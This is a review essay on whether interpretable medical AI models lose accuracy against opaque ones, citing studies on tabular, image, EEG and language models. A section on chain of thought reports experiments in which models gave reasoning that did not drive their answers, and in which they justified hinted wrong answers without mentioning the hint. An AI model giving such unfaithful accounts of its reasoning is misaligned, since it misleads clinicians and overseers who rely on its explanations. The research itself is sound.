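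Later studies of single diseases have found similar results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the averages are weak evidence about which method is better. The review attributes the wide range for machine learning to small samples and overfitting. *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, found that logistic regression did best among the main models, with the random forest close behind.

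Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) compared a program that learns if-then rules with four other methods on five small public datasets. The rules classified 74% of heart patients correctly, while a neural network classified 81% correctly. On three other datasets, the rules were one to four percentage points less accurate than the best opaque model.

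On chronic kidney disease, the rule program was right 62% of the time and the neural network 95%. The rule program's scores are almost what it would have got by diagnosing every patient with the disease, so it seems to have learned nothing useful from this table. The gap is therefore not strong evidence for opaque models, since another readable model might have done much better.

### Foundation models for tables

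The 2019 analysis also came before a new kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance on a large number of tables so that it can make predictions from a table it has never seen. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 of them.

TabPFN is the best-known model of this kind. A hospital gives it the records and outcomes of past patients and the record of a new patient, and the network makes a prediction without further training. Version 2 suited tables of up to 10,000 rows, and TabPFN-3 can handle a million. Training on other tables may reduce the estimation error that limits flexible models on small datasets, which could change how they compare with simpler ones. TabPFN is also harder to inspect than an ordinary network, because the hospital's own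 patients are part of the input and there is no separate formula for its ward.

Benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN with logistic regression on nine clinical classification tasks. TabPFN had the higher AUC on seven and logistic regression on two, but the difference was 0.016 or less on eight of them. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers many small tabular datasets, some of them medical, and *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The table gives some of the scores from all three papers, and higher scores are better.

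| Dataset | Source | Other model | Other model's score | TabPFN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models* | Logistic regression | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| COVID-19 | *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models* | Logistic regression | 0.727 | 0.743 |
| Kidney | *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models* | Logistic regression | 0.688 | 0.818 |
| Breast cancer | *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* | Logistic regression | 0.852 | 0.885 |
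| Breast cancer | *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* | XGBoost | 0.773 | 0.885 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* | XGBoost | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* | XGBoost | 0.792 | 0.759 |

On the breast cancer table, logistic regression easily beat XGBoost but lost to TabPFN, which fits the idea that pretraining helps when data are scarce. On the two intensive-care databases, TabPFN-3 scored about 0.03 lower than the boosted trees. A developer who wants the best opaque model therefore has to try more than one, and a readable model that matches only the newest may still score lower than the best.

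The kidney result is the exception to the general pattern. Its gap of 0.13 suggests that the kidney data contain curved relationships or combinations of characteristics that a plain logistic regression cannot represent. An additive model with pairwise terms can represent many of these, but none of the figures in the table compares TabPFN with such a model. That comparison would be a much better measure of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

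Evidence from outside medicine also counts against the strongest form of Rudin's claim. Loan defaults, like many medical outcomes, are noisy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on each of the 14 loan-default datasets. If the two models were equally good and the datasets independent, one of them would come out ahead on all 14 only about once in 8,000 times. So a neural network can have a consistent advantage on noisy tables, at least over a linear model. But a higher AUC on every dataset does not show that the advantage is large, and on the FICO data an additive model had done better than every opaque model it was compared with.

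### Hospital falls

*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost, an opaque model, with a revised version of the point score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge which patients are likely to fall. XGBoost was clearly more accurate. The developers of the original score had set its points from published evidence and clinical judgement. The researchers used about 34,000 hospital stays to calculate better points. Their revised score keeps the same form, adds some information from the patient's record and never gives a lower score for a more serious finding.

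| Model | Readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Current point score | Yes | 0.86 |
| Revised point score | Yes | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.94 |

With so many patients, a gap of 0.03 is far too large to be due to chance. But the revised score is a simple sum of points, so the study does not show whether an additive model with pairwise terms would have closed the gap.

It is also unclear whether XGBoost was better at predicting falls. Only 498 of about 54,000 stays included a fall, and nurses prevent some falls by taking precautions with patients who seem likely to fall. The researchers therefore labelled patients mainly by the precautions they received, such as bed alarms or constant observation. Patients who consistently had at least six of these in three days counted as high risk, and those with no more than one as low risk. XGBoost may only have been better at predicting which patients nurses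 take precautions with. A third of the patients who fell and had a clear label were labelled low risk.

The revised score may itself have this problem. The current tool gives five points for a fall in the six months before admission, and the revised one gives none. Anyone who reads the new score can see this change and ask whether the labels caused it, as the Pittsburgh researchers did with the asthma rule.

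Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also report that, at the lower of the tool's two cut-offs, the current and revised scores both flag 95% of high-risk patients, but the revised score flags 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the current one. Their figures for the higher cut-off show that, of the patients who actually fell, the current score put 37% in the top category and the revised score put 50% there. But the revised score also put 24% of all other patients in that category, up from 13%, so much of the improvement came from flagging more people. The researchers do not estimate how many patients would benefit from XGBoost's further gain of 0.03.

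### When a gap changes decisions

A gap can be real and still too small to matter, so a hospital has to translate it into patients. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients will have some complication, and the hospital accepts false alarms for 30% of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the number of complications that the model catches depends on its AUC:

| AUC | Complications caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
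|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75 | 270 |
| 0.81 | 76 | 270 |
| 0.83 | 80 | 270 |

With a gain of 0.01, a model finds one or two more patients per 1,000, and with a gain of 0.03 it finds about five more. On a single ward, staff may miss more patients than that because they are too busy to answer alerts. In a national programme covering a million people, the smaller gain would still mean finding about 1,600 more patients. Whether finding them helps depends on what doctors can do for them, so a gap that is trivial for a mild complication could be important for a deadly but treatable one.

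Decision curve analysis, which Hu and colleagues recommend, puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ patients) − (false alarms ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest predicted risk at which the doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% in effect accepts nine false alarms for each complication caught, so each false alarm cancels a ninth of the benefit of a true alarm. In the example, the net benefit is 0.045 for the model with an AUC of 0.80 and 0.050 for the one with 0.83. The difference is equivalent to catching five more complications per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

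The result also depends on calibration, which AUC does not measure. If a model estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value, a doctor who means to act at a 10% risk will act at 5%, and the extra false alarms can easily outweigh a small advantage in AUC. Of the 71 studies in the 2019 analysis, 56 did not report calibration, and only one measured whether the model would lead to better decisions.

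## The accuracy cost on medical images and text

Doctors understand the inputs to a model of patient records, such as age and blood pressure, but a single pixel in a medical image means little to them. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses mammograms of 1,520 by 912 pixels, or about 1.4 million brightness values each. An additive model could fit a curve to every value, but a radiologist would learn nothing from the curves, because the same pixel may show a tumour in one patient and healthy tissue in the next. If a patient stands slightly further to the left, nearly every value changes while the diagnosis stays the same. Shrinking the images would reduce the number of inputs but could remove signs of disease. Ghosh and colleagues point out that general-purpose models often work at reduced resolution and miss microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign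 of cancer.

The meaning of a word in a doctor's notes also depends on its context. "Fever" suggests an infection in "fever since Monday" but not in "no fever", and "breast cancer" may refer to the patient's mother.

A readable model of images or text has to learn features that people recognise before it can use them to make predictions. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra thinks such models are unlikely to match opaque ones on images, because they depend on people's understanding of a disease, which would have to grow as fast as data and computing power. Rudin argues that accurate readable models usually exist for noisy tabular data, but treats image recognition as the main exception. But researchers have built readable models for medical images, so their loss of accuracy can be measured.

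### Concept models

A concept model, or concept bottleneck model, identifies named findings and then makes a diagnosis from them. *xAI-CV* (2025), a review of explanation methods for images, credits the idea to Pang Wei Koh and colleagues. For a photograph of a mole, it could work like this:

1. Dermatologists choose a list of findings. The public dataset Derm7pt has labels for seven, including streaks and a blue-whitish veil over the lesion.
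2. A neural network learns to score each finding from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).
3. A simple formula predicts the diagnosis from these scores, using nothing else in the image.

In an invented example, the formula starts at −3 on the log-odds scale, then adds 2 times the score for a veil and 1.5 times the score for streaks. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 0 and the predicted risk of melanoma is 50%. A dermatologist who realises that the "veil" is a reflection from the lamp can set the veil score to 0, which lowers the total to −1.8 and the predicted risk to 14%.

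This kind of correction is a big attraction of concept models, but it is less dependable than the example suggests. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that when images come from a new source, corrections often need specialised medical knowledge and do not consistently improve performance.

The network in the second step is as opaque as any other, but a doctor can check its scores by looking at the mole. Those scores are often wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), two networks that scored the Derm7pt findings had average AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85. A wrong score can produce a wrong diagnosis even if the formula is perfect.

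Accuracy also suffers if the list leaves out something important. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), forcing every prediction through the named findings often makes the model less accurate than an opaque network. The size of the loss depends on the task. When Koh and colleagues used X-rays to grade knee arthritis in 2020, their concept models did about as well as an ordinary network. Radiologists define those grades largely by bone spurs and joint narrowing, which were both among the concepts, so the list left out very little.

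Few diseases have such a convenient list of concepts. Developers sometimes ask a language model to write one, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) found that the lists for skin lesions often included things a photograph can't show, such as "warm to the touch". The same study compared several concept models on skin lesions and other images, and found that accuracy always rose when each explanation used more concepts. A developer can therefore recover some accuracy by accepting longer explanations.

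### How information leaks past the concepts

Some concept models are accurate because they are less readable than they look. Suppose dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside suspicious moles before photographing them. If the developer trains the network and the formula together, the network may learn to raise its veil score whenever the picture contains a ruler. This improves the diagnosis on the training data, but the dermatologist sees a high score for a veil when the network has detected a ruler. Researchers call this leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* left one competing method out of its comparison because leakage had made it "effectively a black-box".

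Other developers deliberately add unnamed units beside the concepts to carry extra information to the final formula. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand. It instead trains the formula to imitate an opaque model. This may recover some accuracy, but *AnyBottle* (2026), which also trains a concept layer to match an opaque model, warns that the copy may reproduce the original's shortcuts without exposing them.

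Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to a location in the image. A dermatologist could then see, for example, that the model's evidence for a veil came from a ruler in the image. The researchers report that their model predicts about as well as standard concept models on medical images, so adding this check to a concept model seems to reduce accuracy little. The comparison does not show how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing a concept model in the first place.

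### Prototype models

A prototype model bases its diagnosis on similar examples. In the usual design, called ProtoPNet, a network turns each part of an image into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored lists called prototypes. A simple formula then adds up the similarities. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest match from a real image that has the same diagnosis, so that a doctor can look at it. Bektaş and Gönen favour prototypes that are real patients so that doctors can consult the actual medical record.

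Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, adapted this design to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists search these recordings for brief spikes between seizures, which are a sign of epilepsy. The final model, ProtoEEG-kNN, handles a one-second recording as follows:

1. A network turns each of the recording's 37 channels into a list of numbers.
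2. The program compares each channel with the same channel in all 12,411 training recordings. It uses the network's numbers and some simpler measures, such as the range of the signal.
3. It gives more weight to channels in which the network detects a spike when it receives that channel alone.
4. It finds the ten most similar recordings. Eight specialists had judged whether each of these contained a spike, and the prediction is the average share who thought it did.

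Tang and colleagues tested several models on 1,937 recordings from other patients. For 100 recordings, they also asked four neurologists and a specialist in training to rank the best match from each of three models, along with a recording picked at random from those with the same label.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | How often experts ranked its match first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeNet (opaque) | 77.1% | 0.844 | Not applicable |
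| Deep kNN, an earlier method based on similar cases | 77.2% | 0.805 | 37% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, a version with fewer stored examples | 80.2% | 0.866 | 5% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.2% | 0.876 | 47% |
| Random recording with the same label | Not applicable | Not applicable | 10% |

ProtoEEG-kNN, the readable model, was right about 78 more recordings than SpikeNet, the opaque one. But the comparison may overstate its advantage. Tang and colleagues built ProtoEEG-kNN from SpikeNet and trained it further on their own recordings, but they seem to have tested SpikeNet without retraining it. An opaque network with the same extra training might have done just as well. They have also not yet tested ProtoEEG-kNN on patients from elsewhere.

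EEG-ProtoPNet was almost as accurate as the final model, yet experts liked its matches less than random ones. The network measures similarity between lists of numbers, and two recordings can have similar lists for a reason that no neurologist would recognise, such as interference from the same machine. A prototype model's prediction can therefore depend on information that its readable part doesn't show. A doctor who sees the two recordings side by side may think of a medical reason for the match that had nothing to do with the prediction.

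*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in heart tracings. It compared two models, one that learned its prototypes without any diagnoses and another that learned them from labelled tracings. Seven final-year medical students judged 91% of the first model's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, but only 66% of the second's. The second model was more accurate, with an average AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.881. Further training on labelled tracings raised the first model's AUC to 0.911, but the students did not assess that version. The study covered only 20 cases, all of which both models had diagnosed correctly, so it cannot show whether better examples would help anyone notice a mistake.

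Prototypes can also be too vague. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier prototype models for mammograms based their comparisons on large areas of the image when only a small part was relevant. It proposes a model with prototypes of several sizes.

### Breast cancer risk

The loss of accuracy is clearer for mammograms. Mirai is an opaque network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024, *AsymMirai*) suspected that Mirai relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences. AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai's network, which extracts features from the images, and replaces the rest with a comparison of the same area in both breasts (Health Tech World, *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*).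 A radiologist can see which area produced the score.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, while Mirai had 0.84 and 0.71. They conclude that the simpler model approximates Mirai's predictive power. That description is generous, since the gap is 0.05 at both one and five years, larger than the gap between the readable and opaque models of hospital falls. AsymMirai uses only one kind of evidence, though, and a readable model that used more might do better.

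These results only partly support the idea that noise helps readable models match the accuracy of opaque ones. Both tasks are noisy, since the eight specialists disagreed on 81% of the EEG recordings and a mammogram cannot show for certain who will have cancer in five years. Yet the readable model was more accurate than the opaque one on EEG and less accurate on mammograms.

### Why writing out the steps can help

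Large language models are opaque, but they can read a patient's notes and reply with a diagnosis and several paragraphs of reasoning in plain language. BMJ's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) calls this "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from knowing how a system works internally.

Writing out the steps, known as chain of thought, can also make a language model's answer more accurate. The model produces text in small pieces, with limited computation for each, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next piece. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, from a syrup with 24 mg in each millilitre. To answer immediately, the model has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything. If it first writes that the child needs 180 mg, it only has to divide 180 by 24 to get 7.5 ml. In a case like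 this, the developer does not have to choose between accuracy and readable steps, because the steps help make the answer accurate.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), from a Harvard-affiliated group, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Transparency is "necessity-based" when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its steps, as with a mysterious illness. It is "propensity-based" when the model explains itself only because it has learned to, as with an obvious abnormality on an X-ray. The group considers the second kind much less stable and warns that future models may reason in internal states that nobody can read.

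We can test for this distinction by checking whether a model does just as well without writing out its reasoning. If it does, the written reasoning was not necessary for that task. Many medical tasks seem to be of this kind. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 language models on tasks based on real clinical text, and 86% of them did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. Even when the written steps are necessary, they may be incomplete, since a model could write out a correct calculation and omit another fact that influenced its advice.

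### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of written reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions, using 14 language models in all.

In the first test, the researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, the models left the change out of their reasoning and kept the same answer 73% of the time. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But a model that worked through the question should normally have mentioned the new fact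 in its reasoning.

Next, the researchers damaged the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a key word, and had each model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Finally, they had nine models answer without written reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not determine the answer. They do not claim that it was false or useless to a reader. A model could also have ignored the damaged reasoning and worked out the answer again, because the question was still intact. Even so, the tests together suggest that these models routinely generated reasoning without relying on it for their answers. Most of the models were small, and exam questions often test recall, so the results may not apply to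 a much stronger model working through a complicated case.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The researchers removed the information behind one reasoning step at a time from each question, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor might also reach the right answer without one of them.

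Their other main experiment is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that one of the wrong options was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option after a hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint in the reasoning | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Because the models rarely made mistakes without a hint, the hint must have caused most of the wrong answers. Yet two of the models almost always wrote a medical justification that didn't mention it. In a hospital, if a referral letter named the wrong disease, a model could similarly argue for that disease without mentioning the letter, and the doctor might take the argument as independent confirmation. The program that searched for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones, although it agreed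 with the researchers' own reading in the sample they checked.

Models may be able to report such influences if instructed to. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested 11 models outside medicine and found that they mentioned what had influenced their answers 21% of the time by default, but every time when explicitly instructed to. The instruction is therefore worth adding to medical systems. Tests that change the input would still be needed, because a model that lists every possible influence may include some that made no difference.

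### How accurate the models are

The models that scored 86% to 92% in the study by Afolabi and colleagues were released in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Exam questions are also easier than practice because they supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 language models, which were getting better at diagnosing from full information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

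Microsoft set a harder test in June 2025, using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI began with a short summary of each case and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. None of the AI systems tested was readable. Microsoft's best system, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. A group of experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet.

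DXplain, a program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, is the closest thing to a readable competitor to these language models. It stores how strongly thousands of findings point to each disease, and can show which of a patient's findings support a diagnosis. In 2025, Mitchell Feldman and colleagues compared it with 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. The differences were not statistically significant, so the readable system at least kept up with the language models. Those models are now far out of date, and a comparison with current ones could turn out very differently.

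DXplain also had help from doctors, who had to enter the findings in the program's own vocabulary, whereas language models can extract features from free text themselves. A hospital could use a language model to turn the notes into a list of findings, then give that list to a readable system. This would be a concept model for text, and a doctor could check each finding against the notes. Like other concept models, it would lose any information that did not fit the list.

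## Choosing between an accurate opaque model and a transparent one

On patient records, the best transparent model is often about as accurate as the best opaque one, so a hospital loses little by choosing it. Sometimes the opaque model is more accurate, as Mirai was compared with the transparent AsymMirai in predicting breast cancer risk. The hospital must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a model its staff can follow. In 2019, London argued that it should give up none without good evidence that patients would benefit.

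### London's argument for accuracy

People expect experts to explain their decisions, and some experts can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers understand nearly everything that affects it. London argues that medicine is different:

1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.
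2. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and may be unable to say exactly how.
3. Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took them developed more cancer and died more often.
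4. Evidence that something works is therefore often more reliable than a theory about why it works.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

London concludes that, without concrete assurance of benefits that offset these risks, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". His position still allows choosing a readable model when someone can show such a benefit. He also says that developers should test opaque models on several datasets and then in trials against usual care, and that hospitals should keep checking them after adoption.

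The third premise supports testing more than it supports opaque models. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies relied on an untested theory, but a hospital choosing between two models can test both. Most of the case against the readable model therefore depends on the fifth premise, that its extra errors will harm patients.

The comparison with drugs is also disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. One reply to London in their review is that drug trial results transfer better between places than the performance of AI models does. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. This is a good reason to test every model locally, but not a reason to prefer readable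 models. The first Epic sepsis model was a logistic regression, and its performance also varied widely between hospitals.

Another reply, similar to the one Bjerring and Busch could make about consent, is that a doctor who prescribes lithium can at least explain why it suits this patient. For example, the doctor could say they would not have prescribed it to someone whose age group was missing from the trials. Good system documentation would let a doctor make a similar check on an opaque model, but the doctor could not learn from it whether the model gave too much weight to an old test result.

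### Reliability as a reason to trust

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque models using computational reliabilism, a theory of when a belief is justified. Under this theory, a doctor may believe a model's output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. The doctor doesn't have to see inside the process, just as a nurse can trust a thermometer without understanding its electronics. Evidence of reliability can come from formal tests, checks that small changes in the input do not greatly change the output, the model's record in use, and experts' knowledge of the field.

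Durán and Jongsma accept that questions about responsibility and patients' autonomy remain even when a model's results are trustworthy. They do not claim that reliability justifies every use of a model.

A harder problem for this view is deciding which cases the reliability figure should cover. A model that is correct for 97% of 10,000 patients could still be correct for only 70% of the 200 who have a rare condition. A doctor treating one of those 200 should care about the 70% figure, but may never learn it if the developer reported only the average.

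Hospitals reduce errors by investigating serious failures and fixing whatever caused them. If an opaque model caused a failure, the investigators may be unable to say what went wrong or whether it will happen again. They can test the model by changing its inputs, but this is slower than reading a transparent model's formula and less certain to find the cause.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than doctors

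Demanding explanations only from machines may seem unfair if doctors' reasoning is opaque too. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues raised this possible double standard in 2019, pointing out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A doctor's account of a diagnosis may therefore be no more faithful than a post hoc explanation of a neural network.

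Several philosophers think AI should meet a stricter standard than doctors. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (Prince and Savulescu, 2025) describes some of their arguments. Some hold that AI that cannot be explained should have to be much more accurate than doctors. Maclure argues that bias among doctors does not excuse the same bias in a machine. Hendrik Kempt and colleagues point out that when a doctor cannot explain how a piece of equipment works, a technician or developer usually can, but nobody can explain how an opaque model works.

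Another reason to be stricter with models than with doctors is that a fault in a model can harm patients at hundreds of hospitals at once, while a doctor's misconception harms that doctor's own patients. This justifies stricter testing, but not necessarily requiring an explanation. Hospitals can also test a model more thoroughly than they could test any doctor, by running it on 10,000 old cases and counting its errors in every group of patients.

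The comparison with doctors may show that a hospital can reasonably use an opaque model where it would otherwise rely on a doctor's judgement alone, but it does not show that the hospital should prefer that model to a readable one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make this point in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that the comparison is a powerful argument against banning opaque AI, but think readable systems may still have advantages that justify choosing them.

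### The reply from clinical use

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London too quickly assumes that a more accurate model will make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it sensibly, and clinicians may ignore a system they cannot understand. If they do, a less accurate model that they understand could lead to better care, and an automatic preference for accuracy would be a prejudice that could kill patients.

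Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a computer's advice even when following it would give better results. Research suggests it is most common when people have expertise in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or find the system opaque. All three often apply to doctors. However, the study cited for the effect of opacity tested an AI that recommended jokes, and a radiologist may respond differently to a tested medical device.

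Clinicians also differ in what they want from AI. In a study of pathologists, some wanted the system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of a slide for them to judge, and one said it did not have to be very accurate for this purpose. Hatherley and colleagues add that if enough clinicians insist on readable systems, developers have a reason to build them, even if the preference is mere prejudice, because a system helps nobody if it isn't used.

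That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a hospital could try to overcome clinicians' prejudice against a better model by showing them its results. But the general point is sound. A hospital should compare the decisions its staff make with each model, not only the models' scores. Hatherley and colleagues do not reject opaque models, and they expect some to prove good enough to justify their use.

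### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much better clinicians would have to use a readable model to make up for its lower accuracy. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right. Let w be the share of its right answers that clinicians wrongly override, and c the share of its errors that they catch and correct. Then:

team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

In this invented example, an opaque model is right 90% of the time and a transparent one 87%. Clinicians using the opaque model override 5% of its right answers and correct 10% of its errors, so the accuracy of clinician and model together is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. The table applies the formula to 10,000 hypothetical patients.

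| | Model right | Right answers overridden | Errors corrected | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model (w = 5%, c = 10%) | 9,000 | 450 | 100 | 8,650 |
| Readable model, used in the same way | 8,700 | 435 | 130 | 8,395 |
| Readable model, more errors corrected (c = 30%) | 8,700 | 435 | 390 | 8,655 |
| Readable model, fewer right answers overridden (w = 2%) | 8,700 | 174 | 130 | 8,656 |
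| Readable model, clinicians more sceptical (w = 9%, c = 30%) | 8,700 | 783 | 390 | 8,307 |

Clinicians using the readable model would have to correct about 30% of its errors to match the opaque model, three times as many as before. If the gap between the models were one percentage point instead of three, they would need to correct 18%.

Clinicians could also close the gap by overriding 2% of the model's right answers instead of 5%. This much smaller change has the same effect because the model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Readability might therefore help more by reassuring clinicians about good advice than by exposing bad advice. The last row shows the risk that reading the model's reasons simply makes clinicians more sceptical. They would then correct more errors but also reject more good advice, and the team would do worse than if they had used the readable model without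 becoming more sceptical.

In this example, the hospital would do best by following the opaque model every time, which would give 9,000 right decisions. Clinicians who check the opaque model improve on that only if they correct more than 45% of its errors. To beat 9,000 with the readable model, they would have to correct about 57% of its errors. This weakens the argument that opaque models are acceptable because a doctor will check the output, since here checking leads to more wrong decisions.

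Most trials have tested post hoc explanations, so there is little evidence about c for models that are readable by design. Explanations seldom helped clinicians reject bad advice in those trials, which gives little reason to expect a threefold rise.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. The two teams that tie in the table each make about 1,350 errors, but if 300 of the opaque team's errors are missed cancers and only 250 of the readable team's are, the readable model is better. The formula also omits clinicians' time and assumes that a stays the same. A model's accuracy may fall at a new hospital, and staff who can read the model might notice the problem sooner.

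### What patients and the public choose

The people harmed by these errors may have their own view of the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Studies of public opinion seem to contradict each other, partly because they offered people different choices.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, organised two citizens' juries in England. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question. They then voted on which of three automated systems an organisation should use in each of four settings.

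| System | Diagnosing stroke | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical settings, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. They said it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys, and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors made the diagnosis. In the other two settings, jurors saw more use for an explanation, since a rejected job applicant could learn from it. The choice of witnesses may have influenced this difference. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses for the other settings were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

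A Danish study seems to show the reverse. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,027 adults to make 12 choices each between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six features, to measure how much each feature influenced their choices. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore. The table shows four of the features.

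| Feature | Share of influence, Denmark | Share of influence, Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the AI is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well someone can explain the AI's advice | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested the AI for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How good the AI's advice is | 6.6% | about 9% |

Even the worst system on offer was as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept a bad one to get an explanation. These figures therefore do not show that people care little about accuracy. Price would likewise seem to hardly matter in a survey of car buyers if every car cost nearly the same. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if they had included less accurate systems.

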